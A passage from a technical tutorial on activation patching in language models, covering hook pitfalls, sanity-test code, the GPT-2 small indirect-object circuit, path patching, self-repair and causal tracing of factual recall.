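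Putting a whole centred residual stream into the original GPT-2 leaves the prediction unchanged, because the normalisations remove the mean. But centring can change a probe's score. If the probe's direction is w and the original activation h has mean m, the score changes from w·h to w·h − m × (the sum of w's entries). A sparse autoencoder trained on one version and used on the other has the same problem. It is simplest to take all activations in an experiment from models loaded the same way.

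### Tokens and positions

Marín also studied Qwen2 1.5B, whose tokenizer splits some of the answers into several tokens. The code read the activation at the last position, which for those answers held only a fragment. The measured preference for the right answer stayed at 0.50 at every layer, as if the model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Marín now thinks this was probably a measurement fault, so the result doesn't show that a 1.5-billion-parameter model is too small for the task.

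TransformerLens adds a start-of-text token by default for most models, but its *Releases* page lists the Bloom family as an exception since version 2.9.0. Chat templates, which mark each speaker's turn, often include a start-of-text token too. If the user formats a message with the template as a string and then tokenises that string in the usual way, the tokenizer may add a second one. Passing `add_special_tokens=False` to the tokenizer prevents this. If the experiment concerns the start of the model's reply, the template call also needs `add_generation_prompt=True`, because otherwise the last position may belong to the end of the user's message. Printing the tokens with their positions reveals all of these mistakes.

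When prompts in a batch have different lengths, padding on the right makes `logits[:, -1]` read a padding token for the shorter prompts. Padding on the left lines up the last positions, but GPT-2 then gets the wrong position vectors. If the ten-token aunt prompt shares a batch with a 13-token prompt, three padding tokens precede it, and a plain forward pass gives its tokens positions 3 to 12 instead of 0 to 9. Hugging Face therefore advises padding GPT-2 on the right. Llama models use only the distance between tokens, so the shift alone isn't a problem for them.

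If a GPT-2 experiment needs left padding, it should pass the attention mask and corrected positions:

```python
positions = (mask.cumsum(-1) - 1).clamp(min=0)
logits = model(ids, attention_mask=mask, position_ids=positions).logits
```

Updating a library can change how it handles padding. A user reported in the Hugging Face forum thread *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions* that the same left-padded input gave different hidden states in different versions. NDIF, which develops nnsight, has fixed a bug that overwrote attention masks during batching. Prompts of equal length avoid the problem because they need no padding, and most patching experiments need them anyway so that positions match between runs.

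### Precision and expert switching

Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by storing fewer digits. For magnitudes between 64 and 128, it can only represent multiples of 0.5. If the logits of " sister" and " brother" are both near −100, their difference is also a multiple of 0.5, and a patch that changes it by 0.1 may seem to do nothing. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, has steps of 0.0625 in that range. Converting the logits to 32 bits afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits.

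According to the migration checklist in *Transformers v5.0.0*, scripts that relied on the old 32-bit default may now load models in lower precision. Passing `dtype=torch.float32` when loading sets 32-bit precision explicitly.

Rounding has larger effects in mixture-of-experts models. For each token, a router scores the experts, and the model runs only the top few. If it runs two, and the second and third experts score 1.001 and 1.000, an error of 0.002 can replace the second expert with the third, whose output may be very different. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the errors in Mixtral's half-precision logits, relative to the original model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or using a more precise number format.

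A patch can also change which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses. Hugging Face's *MoE routing capture and replay recipe* shows how to record the experts used in one run and force another run to use the same ones. Comparing the patch's effect with and without replay would show how much of it depends on the change of experts. The result with replay could mislead on its own, because the patched information may normally affect the answer by changing the experts.

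### Hidden patterns, repeated passes and parallel streams

Hooks can't read the whole attention pattern from fast attention code, which computes the heads' results in blocks and never stores the whole pattern. nnterp switches to the eager code and reads the pattern from a variable inside the attention function. Dumas warns that this may break if Hugging Face renames the variable.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models can't use PyTorch's standard fast attention because their "attention sinks" need the full attention scores, according to Hugging Face's *gpt oss* page. A sink is an extra learned score for each head that is included in the softmax but doesn't belong to any token. The weights on the real tokens therefore sum to less than 1, so a correct hook would fail nnterp's test that they sum to 1. Support for gpt-oss attention patterns was still unfinished when the nnterp paper came out.

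During text generation, a hook that saves activations under a fixed name, like `save_residual` in the previous section, keeps only those from the last forward pass. Appending to a list keeps them all, but the first entry covers the whole prompt and each later entry covers one token.

nnsight offers `tracer.iter` to loop over the passes. In version 0.6.2, a loop over `tracer.iter[:]` waits forever for another pass, so any code after it in the same block never runs. A bounded range such as `tracer.iter[:5]` avoids this.

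Some newer architectures use hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. Learned weights control how the streams mix and what each layer reads from and writes to them. With four streams, the activation for the aunt prompt might have the shape 1 × 10 × 4 × 768. A patch meant to replace everything at a layer has to cover all four streams. Patching only one leaves information from the original run in the other three, so a weak effect is poor evidence that the layer doesn't matter.

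### Speed on large models

Hugging Face's code generates text slowly, which becomes a problem on large models. Many users generate text with vLLM, a faster engine, but it merges tokens from several requests into one forward pass, so an ordinary hook receives tokens from different prompts together. The vLLM-Lens plugin applies an edit to the right tokens by using vLLM's record of where each request begins.

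In May 2026, vLLM-Lens's developers compared it with other tools. Each tool generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Facebook, while saving the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as plain Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's own vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without saving activations.

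These ratios depend on the setup. For the tools built on Hugging Face, the developers started with batches of 512 and halved them until the run fit in memory, while vLLM picks its own batch sizes. They ran everything on the cluster they had optimised vLLM-Lens for, which they say may bias the results, and they did not test nnsight's remote servers. But they expect vLLM-Lens to have a larger advantage in work that applies different edits to different prompts in one batch.

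The comparison with nnsight is also out of date because it used version 0.6.3. The developers found that a version still in progress matched vLLM-Lens's speed on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four. nnsight has since reached 0.8.4 and still supports vLLM, so the choice between the two shouldn't rest on the factor of 10.6.

vLLM-Lens does have a clear use on very large models. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. It only handles the residual stream, however, so experiments on single heads still need TransformerLens, nnsight or custom hooks.

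### Tests to run first

Three quick tests catch most of these faults. The code below runs them on GPT-2 small, using the setup from the previous section and a second prompt that should favour " brother":

```python
other = tokenizer("Alice is my aunt, so my father is her",
                  return_tensors="pt").input_ids

def read(ids, i):
    saved = []
    def hook(module, args, output):
        saved.append(tensor_of(output).clone())
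    with model.transformer.h[i].register_forward_hook(hook):
        logits = model(ids).logits
    return logits, saved[0]

def patch(ids, i, new):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        if isinstance(output, tuple):
            return (new,) + output[1:]
        return new
    with model.transformer.h[i].register_forward_hook(hook):
        return model(ids).logits

def same(a, b):
    return torch.allclose(a, b, atol=1e-3)

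plain, target = model(ids).logits, model(other).logits
assert not same(plain, target)

for i in range(12):
    logits, own = read(ids, i)
    _, foreign = read(other, i)
    assert same(logits, plain)                   # unhooked comparison
    assert same(patch(ids, i, own), plain)       # a run into itself
    assert same(patch(ids, i, foreign), target)  # everything
```

Comparing the model's output with and without hooks checks that reading activations doesn't change it. With a library such as TransformerLens, the same test should compare the library's logits with those of the original Hugging Face model on identical tokens. If weight processing is on, the test should compare log-probabilities instead, because `center_unembed` shifts the logits.

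Patching a run's own activations back into it should also leave the output unchanged. If the code takes the activation from the wrong layer, the output changes, so this test would have exposed the fault in Marín's StableLM-2 code. But the test also passes if the hook never fires.

Replacing the whole residual stream after any layer with the one from the other prompt tests whether a hook works. The patched run should reproduce the other prompt's logits, up to rounding error. A hook that doesn't fire, edits only the first prompt of a batch or misses some positions will fail this test.

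All three tests still pass if the code reads and writes at the same wrong layer. The check in the previous section detects this error by comparing the residual stream just before and just after the edited layer. The tolerance has to be looser in 16-bit precision, and in a mixture-of-experts model an occasional large mismatch may come from a token being routed to a different expert. It therefore helps to repeat a failed test in 32-bit precision before looking for a bug.

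## Patching a name-prediction task in GPT-2 small

Hooks that pass these tests are ready for a full patching experiment. The best-studied example uses a small language task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict " Mary", the name that appears only once in the prompt. Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification. John is the subject, and S1 and S2 are his first and second mentions.

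*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour from the model's output back to its input, and its account became a standard test case for patching methods. The prompts came from 15 sentence templates, filled with random single-token names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

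### A sweep over positions and heads

Patching needs a second prompt with the same number of tokens. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes " John" the right answer. Both prompts have 14 tokens and differ only at position 9, counting from zero. The score for each prompt is the logit of " Mary" minus the logit of " John", so it should be positive for the clean prompt and negative for the corrupted one.

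The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the clean prompt. Save its score, the residual stream after every layer, and the output of every head.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save its score.
3. For each layer and position, run the corrupted prompt again with the residual stream at that one point replaced by the clean version. Record the score.
4. For each head, run the corrupted prompt again with that head's output replaced by the clean version. Record the score.

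The code below uses the GPT-2 setup and the `tensor_of` function from the previous sections.

```python
text = "When Mary and John went to the store, {} gave a drink to"
clean = tokenizer(text.format("John"), return_tensors="pt").input_ids
corrupt = tokenizer(text.format("Mary"), return_tensors="pt").input_ids
assert clean.shape == corrupt.shape
mary = tokenizer(" Mary").input_ids[0]
john = tokenizer(" John").input_ids[0]
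layers = model.transformer.h

def score(ids):
    last = model(ids).logits[0, -1]
    return (last[mary] - last[john]).item()

resid, heads = {}, {}

def save_resid(i):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        resid[i] = tensor_of(output).clone()
    return hook

def save_heads(i):
    def hook(module, args):
        heads[i] = args[0].clone()
    return hook

handles = []
for i, layer in enumerate(layers):
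    handles.append(layer.register_forward_hook(save_resid(i)))
    handles.append(
        layer.attn.c_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(save_heads(i)))
clean_score = score(clean)
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()
corrupt_score = score(corrupt)

def recovered(patched):
    return (patched - corrupt_score) / (clean_score - corrupt_score)

def patch_position(i, p):
    def hook(module, args, output):
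        new = tensor_of(output).clone()
        new[:, p] = resid[i][:, p]
        return (new,) + output[1:] if isinstance(output, tuple) else new
    with layers[i].register_forward_hook(hook):
        return recovered(score(corrupt))

def patch_head(i, h):
    part = slice(64 * h, 64 * h + 64)
    def hook(module, args):
        z = args[0].clone()
        z[:, :, part] = heads[i][:, :, part]
        return (z,)
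    with layers[i].attn.c_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(hook):
        return recovered(score(corrupt))

n = clean.shape[1]
by_position = [[patch_position(i, p) for p in range(n)] for i in range(12)]
by_head = [[patch_head(i, h) for h in range(12)] for i in range(12)]
```

The function `recovered` converts each score to a recovered fraction. This is Marín's recovery formula from the previous section, with logit differences in place of single logits:

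recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the clean score is 3.5, the corrupted score is −3.5, and a patch brings the score to 1.4. The recovered fraction is (1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 4.9 / 7 = 0.70, so the patch moved the score 70% of the way to its clean value. A negative fraction means the patch pushed the model further towards " John", and a fraction above 1 means it raised the score above its clean value. The fractions of different heads don't have to add up to 1.

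A recovered fraction around 0.5 is hard to interpret for this pair of prompts. The clean and corrupted scores in the example above are exact opposites, so a score of 0, where the two names are equally likely, gives a fraction of 0.5. A patch that only damaged the model's ability to tell the names apart would also produce this result. With real scores, the fraction for a score of 0 is −corrupted / (clean − corrupted), which may be somewhat above or below 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, and advise looking at each logit separately.

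Some of the results follow from the architecture, so they are useful checks. The prompts are identical through position 8, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so patching positions 0 to 8 must recover exactly 0 at every layer. After the last layer, patching position 13 must recover exactly 1, because the model computes its prediction from that position alone. After the first layer, the difference between the prompts is still almost entirely at position 9, so patching there should recover nearly everything. The model moves the information to the end of the prompt in the layers where recovery shifts from position 9 to position 13.

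One pair of prompts is enough to test the code but not to draw conclusions about the model. For a set of prompts, it is safer to average the clean, corrupted and patched scores first and then compute one fraction, because a prompt whose clean and corrupted scores are close can produce a very large fraction by itself.

The choice of corrupted prompt also determines which components the sweep can detect. The one above changes both the correct name and its position in the sentence. Swapping the two names throughout, as in "When John and Mary … Mary", changes the correct name but keeps it in first position, so the sweep can't detect components that track only position. Wang and colleagues used prompts with three different names, none of them repeated. Other studies add noise to the embeddings, which the next section covers.

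### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues attributed most of the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes. In a head's label, such as 9.6, the first number is the layer and the second is the head within that layer, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after S1 | Copy information about S1 to the next position |
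| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attend to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Attend to the token after S1 and add to the same signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Read the signal at S2 and turn the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | Attend to the indirect object and raise its logit |
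| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last token | Affect the output noticeably once the name movers are gone |

In the example prompt, the duplicate token and induction heads add a signal at the second "John" indicating that the name has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads copy this signal to the last position, where it changes the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy "Mary" to the output. If this account is right, the recovery in the position sweep should move from position 9 to position 13 around layers 7 and 8.

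Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names by computing the output each would produce if it attended only to a given name. That name had one of the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They also used patching to learn what the S-inhibition heads pass on. The signal could contain the repeated name itself or the place where it first appeared. They took the heads' outputs from prompts in which only one of these had changed and patched them into the original prompts:

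| Signal from the S-inhibition heads | Average logit difference |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 |
| Wrong name, right place | 1.77 |
| Right name, wrong place | −0.99 |
| Both wrong | −3.16 |

Both parts matter, but place has the larger effect. With only the place wrong, the model favored the wrong name on average. The place also seems to be relative to S2, since patching in outputs from prompts with a longer opening left the score unchanged.

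### Path patching

The head sweep can't establish the order of these steps. If restoring head 8.6 raises the score, the head may be writing "Mary" directly to the output, or it may be changing what a later head writes. Ordinary patching measures both effects together because every later layer recomputes from the patched activation.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them. The experimenter chooses a sender, such as head 8.6, and a receiver, such as the query of head 9.9, and then follows these steps:

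1. Run the original prompt and a three-name prompt, and save the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from the three-name prompt, and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Save the query that head 9.9 would compute under these conditions.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only that query with the saved one, and let everything after it recompute. The drop in the logit difference measures the importance of the path from sender to receiver.

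Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 prevents the sender's change from reaching the receiver through them. The MLPs still recompute, so a "direct" effect in this method may pass through them. To measure a head's direct effect on the output, the experimenter uses the final residual stream as the receiver.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had large positive direct effects on the logit difference, and 10.7 and 11.10 had large negative ones. When they patched the paths into the name movers' queries, the four S-inhibition heads had the largest effects. The S-inhibition heads' values at S2 depended on duplicate token and induction heads, and the induction heads' keys depended on the previous token heads.

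### Why denoising and noising disagree

The sweep at the start of this section uses denoising, since it puts clean activations into the corrupted run. Wang and colleagues' path patching is a form of noising. Denoising and noising can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

Suppose a component C produces the right answer when it is on, and whether it is on depends on two earlier components, A and B. Both are on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run. Patching A alone then gives:

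| Arrangement | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0, nothing recovers | 0 AND 1 = 0, the behaviour breaks |
| C = A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1, full recovery | 0 OR 1 = 1, nothing breaks |

Patching B gives the same results by symmetry, so a denoising sweep misses both A and B in the AND arrangement, and a noising sweep misses both in the OR arrangement. Denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour when everything else is corrupted, while noising tests whether the behaviour needs the component when everything else is clean.

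Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for the gap between the two. The effect of noising is the clean score minus the noised score, and the effect of denoising is the denoised score minus the corrupted score. Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction between the component and the rest of the model:

interaction = clean − noised − denoised + corrupted

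The interaction for A is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the AND arrangement and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the OR arrangement. For real heads it takes values on a continuous scale, and it is zero when the effects of the component and the rest of the model are additive.

On 1,000 pairs of original and three-name prompts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 2.575 for name mover 9.9 by denoising, which ranks it first of 144 heads, but only 0.294 by noising, which ranks it twelfth. Noising puts all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads among the top 26, while denoising gives them effects near zero. This is because a three-name prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so even if a patch restores the signal to avoid "John", the name movers have no "Mary" to copy.

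The two methods agree better when the corrupted prompts are more like the originals. The rank correlation between the methods over all heads was 0.51 with three-name prompts and 0.92 with corrupted prompts that only swapped the two names. But with the swapped-name prompts, noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, although it ranks head 5.5 second with three-name prompts. Running both methods with more than one kind of corrupted prompt is worth the extra computation.

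An S-inhibition head might interact with a name mover by changing what the name mover writes, or the model might combine the two heads' outputs non-additively in later computation. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, isolated the second possibility by setting both heads' outputs directly. Changing the S-inhibition head's output then shifted the name mover's contribution by about 2.6% of its usual effect in a typical run, though the largest single shift within a run was typically 17.4%. The interaction stayed small in all eight templates of a preregistered replication. A comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most control measurements were too close to rounding error. The result fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend.

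### Restoring the behaviour finds a cross-section

A patch can reach a recovered fraction of 1 without identifying every component the model uses. For example, head 8.6 reads information that head 3.0 wrote earlier. The clean output of 8.6 includes what 3.0 contributed in the clean run, so restoring that output can recover the score while 3.0 stays corrupted.

At one extreme of the position sweep, restoring position 9 after the first layer recovers nearly everything, even though the S-inhibition heads and name movers have not yet run. At the other, restoring position 13 after the last layer recovers everything, long after the duplicate token heads have run. Each restored activation is a cross-section of the circuit, a place through which all the relevant information passes. A circuit has many cross-sections, and finding one doesn't reveal what comes before or after it.

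Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the behaviour, but denoising the head alone does nothing because "Peace" is still missing. Noising the head breaks the behaviour, so noising finds the complete circuit in this example.

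To test a proposed circuit as a whole, the experimenter keeps it intact and replaces everything outside it. This measures the circuit's faithfulness, or how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour by itself. Wang and colleagues replaced each outside head with its average output over three-name prompts from the same template. The average preserves what these prompts share, such as their grammar, and removes information about which name repeats. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, which fell from 3.56 to 3.10.

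That figure covers attention heads only. All the MLPs stayed in place, and GPT-2 small can't do the task with every MLP after the first layer removed. Faithfulness also gave little reason to prefer this circuit over a simpler one. A version with only 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's score.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the resulting scores. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two scores should match. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the sets that produced the largest mismatch found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original score. The model evidently had other ways of doing the task that the circuit left out.

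### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer to the output. Other heads made up for the loss, an effect now known as self-repair. Wang and colleagues labelled eight of these backup name movers, choosing the ones with the largest direct effect on the output after the removal.

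Self-repair makes important components look unimportant under noising and ablation, as in the OR arrangement. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of another model in which later components made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also reports self-repair on ordinary text across model sizes and families, especially for heads in later layers. The repair was incomplete, so ablating a head still caused a small but noticeable loss.

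Some of the repair comes from the negative name movers and doesn't require another head to take over. These heads lower the logit of a name that the model is about to predict. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads subtract less, so the score partly recovers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10, and finds that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

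Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is an opposition that exists before any ablation. They changed the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps, from their normal values to their values on the same prompt with the names exchanged. If a head switched on only after damage, its response should stay flat at first and then jump. Instead, seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers responded roughly in a straight line, and all seven pushed against the change. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, seven times that of the next head.

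This is good evidence for head 10.7 but weaker evidence for a single explanation of self-repair. The other slopes are small, the straight lines hold only up to a full exchange of the names, and the test covers ten heads in one model.

"Backup" also turned out to be a misleading label for several of the eight heads. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the first two name movers and in an earlier layer than the third, so their outputs can't change when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Among the heads that did change, the effect of 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 went from harming the prediction (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

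An ordinary ablation sweep is a poor way to find backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that it ranks one of the eight documented backups above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking heads by how much their effect grows after the name movers are removed raises the figure to 94%. The experimenter has to find the name movers first, so this method makes sense as a second sweep.

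### How the circuit fares under other tests

The 87% depends on how Wang and colleagues replaced the outside heads. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the same 26 heads with three kinds of replacement. They used a normalised measure of faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (model − empty)

Here "empty" is the score when everything in the circuit is replaced too. The formula has the same form as the recovered fraction. The circuit scored 0.956 with average activations, 0.644 with activations from individual three-name prompts, and 0.906 with constants trained to keep the circuit's output close to the model's. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 87%, which is a plain ratio of logit differences.

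Heads outside the circuit also complicate the empty baseline. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the circuit's 26 heads with their outputs on three-name prompts, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing, so the damage from removing a circuit does not cleanly measure what the circuit contributes.

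Average scores can also hide a circuit's failure to explain the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small picked the wrong name on 884 of Zhang and colleagues' 100,000 test prompts, too few to affect an average much. With activations outside the circuit set to their averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit picked the right name.

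Zhang and colleagues then searched for missing parts of the circuit. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%. Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. When the added heads received information from the word "snack" instead of the original object, such as "bone", the circuit switched back to the right name in 107 of 137 cases. Wang and colleagues' description of the task involves only the names, so it does not account for the object's influence.

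The algorithm that the circuit supposedly carries out doesn't fully explain the model's behavior on other prompts. If the model discarded every repeated name, it should fail when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that mentions the indirect object again. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, but it still got most prompts right.

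Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such prompts and found that it did better than the full model:

| Mentions of the indirect object | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
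| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit's advantage comes from the test procedure. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, the second mention of the subject. The test replaces everything outside the circuit, which removes these heads' signal about the second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads then receive a signal only about "John", which is always the name to avoid. In the full model, one of these heads, 8.6, divides its attention between the two repeated names.

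Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on these prompts. The new circuits reused every head of the original and added connections from more positions. 92% of the connections overlapped for two mentions and 85% for three. However, the simple algorithm no longer describes what the heads do on these prompts.

The results are less favourable when the prompt changes more. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used an automatic method that approximates patching with gradients to find a separate circuit for each of several versions of the task. The versions differed in features such as the number of people or the grammar of the sentence. They then tested each circuit on other versions. In six of the seven pairs of circuits from GPT-2 small, only one circuit worked on the other's version, and in the seventh pair neither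 did. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both circuits worked on each other's versions in three of 14 pairs.

These circuits are not the one Wang and colleagues found. If the circuit for one version of the task also works on a second version, but the second version's circuit fails on the first, the first circuit may contain the second. The pair in which neither circuit worked on the other's version is stronger evidence that GPT-2 small has more than one way of identifying an indirect object.

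## Tracing factual recall, and the choice of corruption and metric

The result of a patching experiment can depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt and measures the change, as research on where language models recall facts shows. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that corrupts the prompt with random noise. Later work found problems with several of the method's design choices, but researchers who edit facts in models still use it.

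### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they kept the same words but added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model lost information about which landmark it was. They then restored one clean activation at a time, for every layer and token position, and recorded how much the probability of "Seattle" rose.

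Meng and colleagues used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and sampled noise ten times for each. The noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings, and it lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Much weaker noise lowered it so little that there was hardly any effect to trace.

Restoring the residual stream had large effects at the last token of the prompt in late layers, as expected, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers.

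The next step was to separate the MLPs from attention. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at once. The largest average effects were:

| Restored activation | Token | Layers | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Last of subject | 15 | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs | Last of subject | Ten, around 17 | 6.6 points |
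| Attention outputs | Last of subject | Ten | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs | Last of prompt | Ten, around 32 | 8.0 points |

The first figure is uncertain, because an appendix to the paper implies a rise of about 6.5 points instead.

Another experiment restored the residual stream at the last subject token but froze that token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

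Not every fact fitted this pattern. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name.

### Noise or another subject

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment with a different kind of corruption. They replaced the subject with another that had the same number of tokens, for example changing a prompt about the Eiffel Tower to one about Kinkakuji Temple, in Kyoto. They built 145 such pairs from Meng and colleagues' data and ran both kinds of corruption on them.

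With noise, restoring five MLPs at a time produced a clear peak around layer 16, but with replacement the peak was hardly visible. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

Part of this gap may arise because the two corruptions remove different information. Noise can remove the information that the subject is a landmark, which a replacement landmark preserves, so the MLPs have more to restore under noise.

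Noise may also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact, since such embeddings never occurred in training. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small on the name-prediction task. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention of the subject with the other name, the heads attended to the name that was now correct. When they added noise to that token instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered only 49% of the logit difference after noising, compared with 104% after replacement.

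Noise doesn't always exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise, up to four times as high. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever a suitable prompt exists, though they don't dismiss the results from noise as illusory. A middle-layer peak that appears only with noise is weak evidence about how the model tells one landmark's city from another's.

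### Probability or logit difference

Causal tracing measures the probability of the right answer. Suppose that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, and let d be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Then

probability of "Paris" = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Suppose also that d is −8 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run, and that three components each add 4 to it when restored:

| Components restored | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" |
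|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | 0.03% |
| Any one | −4 | 1.8% |
| Any two | 0 | 50% |
| All three | 4 | 98.2% |

A sweep restores one component at a time. Restoring each one changes the probability by only 1.8 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss. But it also moves the logit difference a third of the way to its clean value, which correctly reflects that each component contributes a third of the effect.

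Probability is also poor at detecting components that suppress the right answer. If the corrupted run gives "Paris" a probability of 3%, d is about −3.5. A component that raises d by 2 brings the probability up 15.6 points to 18.6%, while one that lowers d by 2 brings it down only 2.6 points to 0.4%. Both change d by the same amount, but the probability can't fall by more than the 3 points it started with.

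Zhang and Nanda found this problem with the negative name mover 11.10. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. With probability as the metric, a suppressing head needed an effect of −0.027 or lower. The right name's probability on the corrupted prompts was only 0.03, so a head had to remove nearly all of it to qualify. Head 11.10's effect was −0.022, so it was detected only with logit difference. When three unrelated names replaced the originals, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither negative name mover.

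The metric also affected the conclusion that the last subject token is special. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of the MLPs at that token over all layers and divided by the total for the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

The last token matters more than the middle tokens with either corruption when the metric is probability. When the metric is logit difference, it matters only slightly more with replacement and matters less with noise.

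### Windows of layers

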